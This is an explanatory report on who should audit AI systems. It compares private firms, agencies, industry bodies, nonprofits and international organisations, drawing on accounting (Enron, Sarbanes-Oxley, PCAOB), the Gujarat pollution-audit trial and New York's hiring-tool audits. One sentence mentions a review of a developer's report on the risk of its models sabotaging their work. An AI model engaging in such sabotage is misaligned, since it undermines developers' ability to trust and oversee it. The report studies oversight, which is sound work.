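# Who should audit AI systems: private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, nonprofits and international organisations compared

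## What is an independent AI audit, and who could carry it out?

In an audit, a person or body gathers evidence about an organisation, a product or a process, judges it against stated criteria, and reports the result to people who rely on it. An AI audit examines an artificial intelligence system, the company that builds or runs it, or both. The audit counts as independent, or third-party, when the auditor neither built the system nor buys it.

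Auditing is much older than AI. In 1844 the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts so that investors could hold the managers of large firms to account. Safety audits developed in response to the dangerous factories of the same century. Since the 1950s social scientists have also run audit studies, often to detect discrimination. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with similar made-up résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces present attempts to audit AI to all three traditions, which differ in purpose. A professional firm audits a client to reassure the people who deal with that client, while researchers who run audit studies often want to expose an injustice. Mökander also warns that the comparison with accounting, though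 useful, has limits.

### Audits, tests, certificates and regulation

A test measures a property of a system. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of TruthfulQA, which asks a language model (the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT) 817 questions from 38 subject areas and produces a percentage score for truthfulness. An auditor can use that score as evidence but still has to determine whether the test measures truthfulness and whether the tested model is the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls measuring properties "evaluation" and checking a specific claim "verification". It uses "audit" to mean a systematic process that draws on such work to assure outsiders that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards.

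A certificate states that a product or organisation meets a standard. An audit can provide the basis for one, but many audits produce only a report. Certification also requires an existing standard, and there were few for general-purpose language models when Mökander and colleagues wrote. They therefore separate compliance audits, which compare a system or company with fixed rules, from risk audits, which use open-ended questions to examine how a system works and what could go wrong. They doubt that compliance audits alone can provide adequate assurance about language models.

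Regulation sets binding rules and penalties, while auditing provides evidence of whether a company follows the rules. A law can itself require independent audits, as New York City's Local Law 144 does where companies use AI to inform employment decisions. Auditors can also work without a law, by checking a company against industry practice or its own policies. Brundage and colleagues see little value in checking a company against its own claims when those claims are trivial, such as a developer's promise only to have thought about safety before a release.

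### First, second and third parties

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the company, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies this classification to AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, as an in-house AI ethics team does. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, examines a supplier. For example, a public authority might check face recognition software for bias before buying it. A third-party audit is conducted by an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for that purpose. The paper's examples are Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it examines a medical AI tool before sale.

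Standards for auditing companies' management systems make the same division. The draft guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) mainly cover internal (first-party) audits and audits of suppliers (second-party), and refer to a separate standard for third-party certification. ISO published the final text, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, in May 2026.

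Internal auditors have better access than external auditors, who depend on what the company will show them. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but they see a higher risk of collusion between an internal auditor and the rest of the company, and they expect managers to ignore findings that threaten the business when no outsider is watching.

People disagree about who counts as a third party. Some include a consultant hired by the company, while others say that being paid by the company rules out truly external oversight. Raji and colleagues also note that academics, journalists and nonprofits have found many of the worst faults in AI systems through work that is not conventionally considered auditing.

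### Three levels of audit

Mökander and colleagues divide AI audits by their object into governance, model and application audits.

In a governance audit, the auditor examines the organisation by reviewing its procedures and quality controls, compiling records of how it developed a model, and mapping who is responsible for what, so that someone is accountable for any failure. The auditor might, for example, check whether a developer followed its own release gate, the set of conditions that a model must meet before launch. At the start of 2026, no frontier developers, the companies with the most capable general models, had undergone a full audit of this kind. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of any such company's safety culture. The closest example they describe is a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of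 sabotage by its own models. METR tested the company's reasoning about risk, a much narrower task than examining how the company runs.

A model audit takes place after a model's initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular product. The auditor wants to know what the model can do and where it fails. Mökander and colleagues suggest starting with four characteristics:

- performance across many tasks
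- robustness, or how the model copes with unexpected inputs
- information security, in particular how easily someone could extract personal data that the model memorised in training
- truthfulness

One proposal for auditing a model that has no fixed use yet is to try it on many possible uses and combine the results. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have done similar tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests revealed safety problems that the developers then fixed.

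An application audit covers a finished product built on a model. In the first part, the auditor checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the developer's intended uses for the underlying model. In the second, the auditor studies the product's effects on users, other groups and the environment, before and after launch, regardless of its purpose and design. One example is the audit of pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job candidates. Harms such as unjust discrimination are mainly a matter for application audits, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and jurisdiction.

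The levels are meant to inform one another. A model audit documents weaknesses, an application auditor checks whether the product's makers took account of them, and a governance auditor checks whether the developer learns from problems that arise in use. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for every company that designs and distributes language models, and would use application audits more selectively. They do not expect one organisation to carry out all three. Governance auditors need to understand how companies work, model auditors need technical skill, and application auditors need to know the field in question, such as medicine or recruitment.

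### What the auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the activity of some of the network's artificial neurons. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it acquired in training), and lets the auditor train it further to see how its behaviour changes. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company developed and deployed the system. This last kind is separate from the others, so an auditor could read the training records without having access to the weights.

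For a thorough audit, Brundage and colleagues would add access to documents, including board minutes, incident reports, decision logs and records of how the company used its computing power. They would also add access to people, from executives and board members to the employees who run a particular process, and an auditor might sit in on meetings. They want auditors to have versions of a model with minimal safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have fulfilled a dangerous request.

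*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum. Querying gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, is easy to repeat, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Broader access may expose trade secrets or help someone attack the system. This position is compatible with the view that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, because it concerns only the least an auditor can work with. Past audits of applications have often had an intermediate level of access. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the pymetrics audit as grey-box and reports that the auditors of a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam had access to its parameters and learning goal.

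How much access an auditor needs depends on the level of the audit. For an application audit, queries and public information are often enough. A model auditor needs the model and its training data on much the same terms as the developer has them. Governance audits demand the most, namely privileged access to facilities, documents and staff. (Mökander and colleagues call this highest level "white-box", so the term covers more in their article than it does in the fourfold scheme.)

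Actual access fell well short of this in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of frontier models could only send queries, and that the developer decided whether to allow more. Even the deepest trials they knew of added only a few things, such as the model's written reasoning, some internal documents and a single staff interview. An auditor with this access could draw some conclusions about a model but very few about the company.

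### Five possible auditors

Mökander and colleagues treat who should conduct audits as outside the scope of their article. In discussing its limitations, however, they list five ways of organising independent audits, each with a counterpart in an older field.

Private service providers could carry out the audits. The technology company would choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with the accounting firms that audit their finances or business ethics. The 2026 pledges to hire outside auditors fall under this arrangement.

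A government agency could audit AI systems instead, under central administration and with money from government, industry or both. This would resemble the FDA's role in approving food and drug substances. An agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology might conduct the audits itself or only authorise them. The EU relies on notified bodies, organisations that check products against EU law.

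An industry body would operate independently but be funded by fees from its member companies. Mökander and colleagues compare it to the British Safety Council, which audits workers' health and safety, although Mökander's own review of the same year counts the Council among non-governmental organisations. Nonprofit organisations would also operate independently, funded by public grants and voluntary donations. They are compared to the Rainforest Alliance, which audits forestry practices. Finally, member countries could run and fund an international organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's audits of nuclear medicine. Those audits are separate from the agency's better-known checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

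The article evaluates these arrangements only briefly. Private providers are under constant pressure to innovate, which helps in a fast-moving field like AI, but they need good relations with technology companies to stay in business, which raises the risk of collusion. A government agency could make audits before market entry uniform and independent. It might also stifle innovation and delay products, and other countries may not accept the judgement of an agency with a national or regional mandate. The article describes industry bodies, nonprofits and international organisations but gives no specific strengths or weaknesses for them.

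They give two reasons for leaving the choice open. Different institutions were already emerging in different sectors and jurisdictions, and any external auditor could use their three-level scheme. They even say that the scheme's feasibility and effectiveness do not depend on institutional design, which is hard to reconcile with their remark in the same passage that an auditing procedure is only as good as the institution delivering it. They are not entirely neutral either, because they close by advising like-minded technology companies to set up and fund an independent industry body to conduct or commission audits at all three levels.

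### Six questions for any arrangement

Calling an audit "third-party" does not guarantee that it is independent. Raji and colleagues argue that if a company selects and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and faces few consequences afterwards, the result may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself. They compare audit systems by five design features: how an audit gets its target and scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges (chiefly access and legal protection), professional standards, and what happens after the audit. In plainer terms, there are six questions to ask about an audit: who picks the auditor, who pays, who sets the criteria, what the auditor may see, who reads the result, and what happens if the result is bad.

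Their survey covers thirteen audit schemes, mostly American, from organic food labels to nursing homes. Ten are third-party schemes. In six of these, the company under audit picks and pays a private auditor, who must be accredited, meaning formally recognised by a higher body. In the other four, a public regulator does the audit itself. Only two of the thirteen schemes, those for company accounts and for greenhouse gas reports in California, require auditors to rotate. Nearly all the schemes use specific standards, and all give auditors some access to confidential information, unlike outsiders who examine AI.

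The research that Raji and colleagues collected bears on each question, but it is strongest on how auditors are selected and paid. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and in a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm under audit. On criteria, one study found that food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made their judgements more accurate and consistent. Evidence is mixed on whether licensing improves the quality of professional work.

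Auditors can be misled even when they seem to have full access. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during periods of inspection, which suggests that hospitals prepared for the visits. A study of the accounting firm PwC's factory labour audits found that managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand, and that the auditors missed major violations. PwC also kept the results confidential, so outside researchers could not check them. Some studies found that food businesses complied better when inspection results became public, but others found no such effect. Repeat audits can show whether a company has fixed a problem, as when they revealed that Facebook's systems were still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after the company had said that this would stop.

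Raji and colleagues describe their evidence as selective and incomplete, and they suspect that the features depend on one another. Good access, for example, may help only an auditor who is also independent. The original descriptions of Mökander and colleagues' five arrangements cover payment and, for private providers, auditor selection, but leave most of the other questions open.

| Arrangement | Source of money | Counterpart in another field | What the counterpart examines |
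|---|---|---|---|
| Private service provider | The technology company | Accounting firms | Company finances, business ethics |
| Government agency | Government, industry or both | US Food and Drug Administration | Food and drug substances |
| Industry body | Fees from member companies | British Safety Council | Workers' health and safety |
| Nonprofit organisation | Public grants and voluntary donations | Rainforest Alliance | Forestry practices |
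| International organisation | Member countries | International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear medicine practices |

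## What does accounting show about auditors paid by the company they audit?

Most of the evidence on company-hired auditors comes from accounting. In most countries, a listed company must have an independent firm audit its accounts every year, and the company chooses and pays that firm. This arrangement has survived repeated scandals, so there is a record of how it fails and what reforms have done to fix it.

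### From engagement to opinion

An audit begins with an engagement letter, a contract in which the company and the audit firm agree the scope, the timetable and the fee. The company's managers prepare the accounts. The auditor studies the business, judges where errors or fraud are most likely, and sets a materiality threshold, the size of error that could change an investor's decision.

Auditors take samples rather than check every transaction, with more weight on large and risky items. They might count part of the stock in a warehouse, trace some of the year's sales from order to payment, and ask banks to confirm balances. They also test internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each large payment. Where the controls work well, auditors can use smaller samples.

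The auditor then issues an opinion. An unqualified or "clean" opinion says that the accounts fairly present the company's position in all material respects. A qualified opinion says the same, except on a particular matter, and an adverse opinion says that the accounts do not fairly present the company's position. If the auditor could not gather enough evidence to judge, it issues a disclaimer. Even a clean opinion offers only reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of serious error.

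Accounting principles govern how the company records its business, and auditing standards govern how the auditor checks the records. The Congressional Research Service (2002) describes the US auditing standards as rules with "carefully defined technical meanings". Following the rules to the letter does not always protect an accountant. In a 1969 criminal case cited in the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), an appeals court treated compliance with accounting principles as evidence of good faith, but not conclusive evidence. The "critical test" was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's finances. Auditors who fail in their duties can face lawsuits from investors, fines or a ban from the regulator and, rarely, prosecution.

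### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron, then the seventh largest listed corporation in the United States, declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms at the time. Enron's board had also allowed Andersen to provide consulting and internal audit services, so the firm was partly reviewing its own work. Prosecutors later described Enron as Andersen's largest single account, according to *United States v. Arthur Andersen, LLP*, a summary of the criminal case by the law firm K&L Gates.

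Much of the trouble came from four entities called the Raptors. They nominally protected Enron against falls in the value of some of its investments, but the protection rested on Enron's own stock, so it would fail if the stock fell too. The outside money came from a fund run by Enron's chief financial officer, which put $30 million into each Raptor and was promised about $40 million back within six months. Andersen had advocated the accounting method that Enron used for these deals. In autumn 2001 Andersen concluded that the method broke accounting principles, and the correction helped to cut Enron's shareholder equity by $1.2 billion. Several directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that this first made them realise Enron was in trouble.

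Andersen had repeatedly raised concerns about the Raptors, though Enron's directors said nobody had told them. The firm nevertheless gave Enron clean opinions. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, warned the company's chairman that many accountants, including Andersen's, had "blessed the accounting treatment", and that this would not protect Enron if the deals became public.

A committee of Enron's own board then investigated. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the committee concluded that Andersen had apparently failed in its professional responsibilities, and it linked $5.7 million of the firm's fees to the partnerships. An Andersen partner called the inquiry a self-review that shifted the blame to others. The objection had some merit, since the Senate investigators found that the directors had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting. But the same investigators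 criticised the board for failing to keep its auditor independent.

Andersen's end came from a different charge, obstruction. Andersen officials knew that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, was about to investigate, and they told staff to follow a document policy that required them to destroy papers. A jury convicted the firm in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, according to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, but by then Andersen had long since stopped auditing public companies.

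### Why a lenient report can pay

Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and must choose between a strict report and a lenient one. A strict report may drive the client away. If the chance of that is p and the client's future fees are worth V, the expected cost of strictness is p × V. A lenient report keeps the client, but someone may discover the problem later. If the chance of discovery is d and the auditor would then lose L through damages, penalties and departing clients, the expected cost of leniency is d × L. An auditor that cared only about money would be lenient whenever p × V exceeded d × L.

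The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Case | p | V | d | L | Cost of a strict report (p × V) | Cost of a lenient report (d × L) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | $5m | 0.05 | $20m | $2m | $1m | Lenient |
| More checking | 0.4 | $5m | 0.2 | $20m | $2m | $4m | Strict |
| Random assignment | 0 | $5m | 0.05 | $20m | $0 | $1m | Strict |
| Consulting doubles the fees | 0.4 | $10m | 0.05 | $20m | $4m | $1m | Lenient |

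In the starting case, leniency saves the auditor $1 million, even though detection would cost four times as much as losing the client. The auditor breaks even at a detection chance of p × V ÷ L, here 10%, so raising d from 5% to 20% makes strictness cheaper. Assigning auditors at random has the same effect without extra checking, because clients can no longer drop an auditor for being strict. If consulting work doubles the fees at stake, the break-even point rises to 20%, and a 20% detection chance leaves the auditor indifferent between leniency and strictness.

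Under random assignment, the client could still bribe the auditor. In this example, any bribe over $1 million would cover the expected cost of leniency. If the chance of detection were 20%, the bribe would have to exceed $4 million. Random assignment also doesn't give the auditor a reason to work hard. If nobody checks the audits, an auditor can save money by doing little work.

The calculation also treats the audit firm as one person. In a large firm, the partner who runs an account may depend on it for most of their standing, while the damage from a scandal falls on all the partners. That partner would give more weight to V and less to L than the firm as a whole would.

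### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

In July 2002 the US Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*. Each of its main auditing reforms affects one or more of the four quantities.

The limits on consulting reduce the value to an audit firm of keeping a client. The firm may no longer do a client's bookkeeping, design its financial information systems or act as its internal auditor, among other services. Partner rotation reduces that value for individual partners, since the lead partner and the reviewing partner must hand over the account after five years, but the firm may stay indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of rotating audit firms, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

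An audit committee, made up of directors who are independent of the managers, now appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. This makes it harder for an executive with something to hide to dismiss the auditor, although the company still pays the auditor's fees.

Finally, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that oversees the auditors of public companies under the SEC's supervision. Its inspections and penalties raise d and L. A compulsory levy on listed companies funds most of its budget, so it does not depend on fees that an audit firm or client could withdraw. The board must inspect firms annually if they regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and other firms at least once every three years. It selects the audits to review. Firms must keep their working papers for at least seven years and have a second qualified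 person approve each audit report, so inspectors have records to examine.

The inspections are only partly public. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls out of the published report if the firm fixes the faults within 12 months. A firm can also dispute a draft report with the board and then ask the SEC to review the final one.

### What the board's inspectors find

The PCAOB's most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed an opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence to support it. The PCAOB (2026) published its latest reports on the six largest firms on 13 August. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Soyoung Ho and Bill Flook, 2026) gives the rate for each firm.

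| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all six firms, the rate was 13% of 312 audits, half the 2024 figure, according to *Audit Insider* (2026), the newsletter of the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group. Smaller firms raise the overall average, which the PCAOB reported as 39% in 2024 and 46% in 2023 for all the firms it inspected. Audits of brokerage firms do worse still. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025.

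Inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky, so these rates do not describe audits in general. A deficient audit also does not mean the accounts were wrong. The CAQ counted only one corrected set of accounts among the companies whose audits made up the 312 inspected. Inspectors measure whether auditors did the work the standards require, which is related to honesty but not the same thing.

The size of the latest improvement has raised doubts. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17% if earlier trends had continued. Under the Trump administration, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to the Canadian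 Accountant. Kramer also notes that the board dated all four of the previous year's reports on a single day, but spread this year's over nine weeks. One explanation would be that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings.

Kramer calls this speculative, and the records that could settle it are confidential by law. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Whichever explanation is right, relying on inspections has a weakness, because a more lenient overseer would be less likely to detect bad audits, yet the published results would improve.

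In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the requirement that an auditor check their internal controls, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). The SEC's chief accountant has also raised the possibility of revising the auditor independence rules, though the CAQ reports that a proposal would come in 2027 at the earliest.

### The Gujarat experiment

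Sarbanes-Oxley left companies choosing and paying their auditors, so it cannot show what would happen if they did neither. The best evidence on that comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports the two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite in their survey of audit schemes. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on the trial.

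Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, the system worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

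The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically within two weeks.
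- In the second year pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the pollution standard. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very clean result. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 23 percentage points. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants in the reformed scheme polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations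 (a measure of how widely plants differ). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Accurate reports put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for large violations.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully where the researchers had assigned and paid them. Better incentives were evidently enough to change much of what these firms reported, without replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This counts against a view that Duflo and colleagues take from psychology, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial.

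The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. They do have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also argue that the parts support one another, because plants could get round fixed pay with bribes if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency wins business as long as plants choose their auditors. The existing safeguards, including a stricter form of rotation than the United States has, had not been enough.

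Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in other sectors or countries. Almost no one had been checking the auditors' work in Gujarat, so there was more to gain than there would be in US accounting, where inspectors already review it. Money raised for the study paid the auditors, but a permanent scheme would need a levy on the plants or a public budget.

### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

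Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until the 1970s, the investors who used the ratings paid for them. Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies often rated the same bond while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market cannot easily explain the rise, because the study compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings also rose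 only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

Jiang and colleagues estimated a modest average effect of about a fifth of a rating category. That was enough to lower the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and save an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Ratings can be higher without being less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a reply to this work, argues that an agency with a contract with the issuer learns more from it in private. After the switch, issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ratings, and the more optimistic ones correctly predicted higher future profits. This is the more direct test of quality because it compares the ratings with what later happened. However, it does not explain why Jiang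 and colleagues found that ratings rose for the bonds where the agency or the issuer had more at stake. Payment by the issuer may well have brought both better information and some favouritism.

Having investors or other users pay for a rating or an audit can also create a conflict of interest, because they may want a particular result. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that raters leaned towards the ratings their investor clients preferred, although less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. The pool in Gujarat avoided this problem because payment did not depend on whether a plant passed.

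### The case for private auditors

None of this evidence shows that private firms are unsuited to auditing. In Gujarat, the improved reports came from the same kind of private firms as the false ones. The researchers changed how auditors were matched with plants and how the auditors were paid.

Private firms have the staff and specialised skill to cover a whole market. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Public inspectors rarely have that reach. In the schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed, they had limited capacity, so they more often responded to complaints or signs of risk than inspected everyone. A company can also hire a private firm when it needs one, without waiting for an agency's schedule, and the firm may already know the business well. Assigning auditors at random would lose some of that knowledge each time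 the auditor changed.

Mökander and colleagues see an advantage in private AI auditors because competition rewards firms that find faster and better methods. Competition can also reward auditors who give favourable reports cheaply. In Gujarat, plants could shop around for such auditors, and audit prices fell below the cost of doing the work. The effect of competition depends on whether the client wants to learn something from the audit or only needs the document.

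Reputation is the main reason to expect honesty from a company-hired auditor. A clean opinion is worth paying for only if lenders and investors trust the firm that signed it, so an auditor with a lot of future business risks losing it by approving false accounts. This makes L, the loss in the calculation above, very large, and Andersen's collapse shows that it can be the entire firm. Yet Andersen had the same reputation to lose while it was approving Enron's accounts, and a large L does little to deter misconduct when the people in charge think detection is unlikely. Andersen's collapse may even have weakened the deterrent for the remaining firms, because a regulator will hesitate to close one of only four able to audit the largest companies.

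### How far the comparison with AI reaches

Accounting has had generations to settle what auditors should check and what counts as adequate evidence, far longer than AI has had. Katja Langenbucher, in *AI Gatekeepers*, a comparison of AI auditors with those in financial markets, points out that even AI researchers disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. AI laws are also new, vague in places, and dependent on standards that other bodies have yet to write.

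AI auditing has no settled standards, which makes the incentive problem worse. A company that wants an easy audit of its AI system may be able to choose a lenient test as well as a lenient auditor, whereas in accounting it can only look for a lenient auditor. Raji and colleagues see this danger in audits of companies' environmental and social conduct, a field so broad and loosely defined that a certificate can become "cheap talk".

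Inaccurate audits are also harder to detect when the subject is AI. In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's accuracy by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later. The PCAOB's inspectors can compare an auditor's papers with written standards. An inspector of AI audits could repeat a well-defined test, but would have difficulty proving that an auditor was wrong to call a system fair or a company's safety procedures adequate. Accounting also requires judgement, even with settled standards, as Andersen showed when it first advocated the Raptors' accounting and later rejected it.

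For AI, it is easier to reduce p and V than to raise d and L. A regulator could stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors even before every audit criterion is agreed, and could bar auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit. But someone outside the audit firm would still need to check its work, and narrow, repeatable tests are the natural place to start.

Reputation is also a weaker safeguard in AI auditing. Langenbucher distinguishes established audit and law firms, which have reputations to protect, from new AI specialists. The specialists may know the technology better, but they have little reputation to lose and so have a rational motive to issue overly positive certificates. Langenbucher advises against making AI auditors strictly liable (liable even without fault), because the public expects a certificate to cover far more than the auditor examined.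 Firms would face lawsuits they could not reasonably defend, and would protect themselves with excessive and inefficient checks. Langenbucher would instead have AI auditors disclose their methods, meet accreditation and independence rules, and deal with something like an audit committee inside each client, whose members could understand both the engineers and the lawyers.

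## How have company-hired auditors of AI systems worked so far?

Employers in New York City and the largest online platforms in the European Union must already hire outside auditors to examine some of their AI systems. Six leading AI companies have promised to do the same, and an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to do so from 2028. Researchers have studied the New York audits most closely.

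### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or screens people for a job or promotion. Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post the results publicly and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts as a separate violation.

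The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a financial interest in either. Anyone else capable of impartial judgement may do the audit, without a licence or an exam.

This is a narrow application audit. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool advances, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 180 of 800 women (22.5%), the ratio for women is 22.5 ÷ 30, or 0.75. A common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases is that a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit under other laws. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

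An audit's findings depend heavily on which data the auditor uses. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose the exclusion. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools several employers' data, as long as it contributed its own. The invented figures below show how pooling can hide a problem.

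| Data used | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 (women) |
| Employer B | 120 of 400 (30%) | 136 of 400 (34%) | 0.88 (men) |
| Both combined | 160 of 500 (32%) | 156 of 500 (31.2%) | 0.98 (women) |

Employer A could post the combined ratio of 0.98 in an audit whose numbers are all correct, even though the tool advances women there at half the rate of men.

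Few employers have posted the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law, which applies only to tools that replace human discretion or "substantially assist" it. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or using a tool the law doesn't cover. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Those tools may have been even-handed, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law did not apply and kept the audit private.

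People who worked within the system were critical too. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Their study, *Auditing Work* (2024), concluded that the law had not established an effective audit regime. The law was vague about which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers settled those questions themselves, in ways that failed to protect applicants. Auditors also struggled to get data and disagreed widely about what made an auditor legitimate.

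*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) is the audit company Eticas.ai's account of its own experience. It describes the law's tests as a minimum and lists difficulties with the metrics, the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered. The company had a broader method for auditing bias, but it built a software tool tailored to the law's requirements. A client who needs an audit only to comply with the law has little reason to pay for more.

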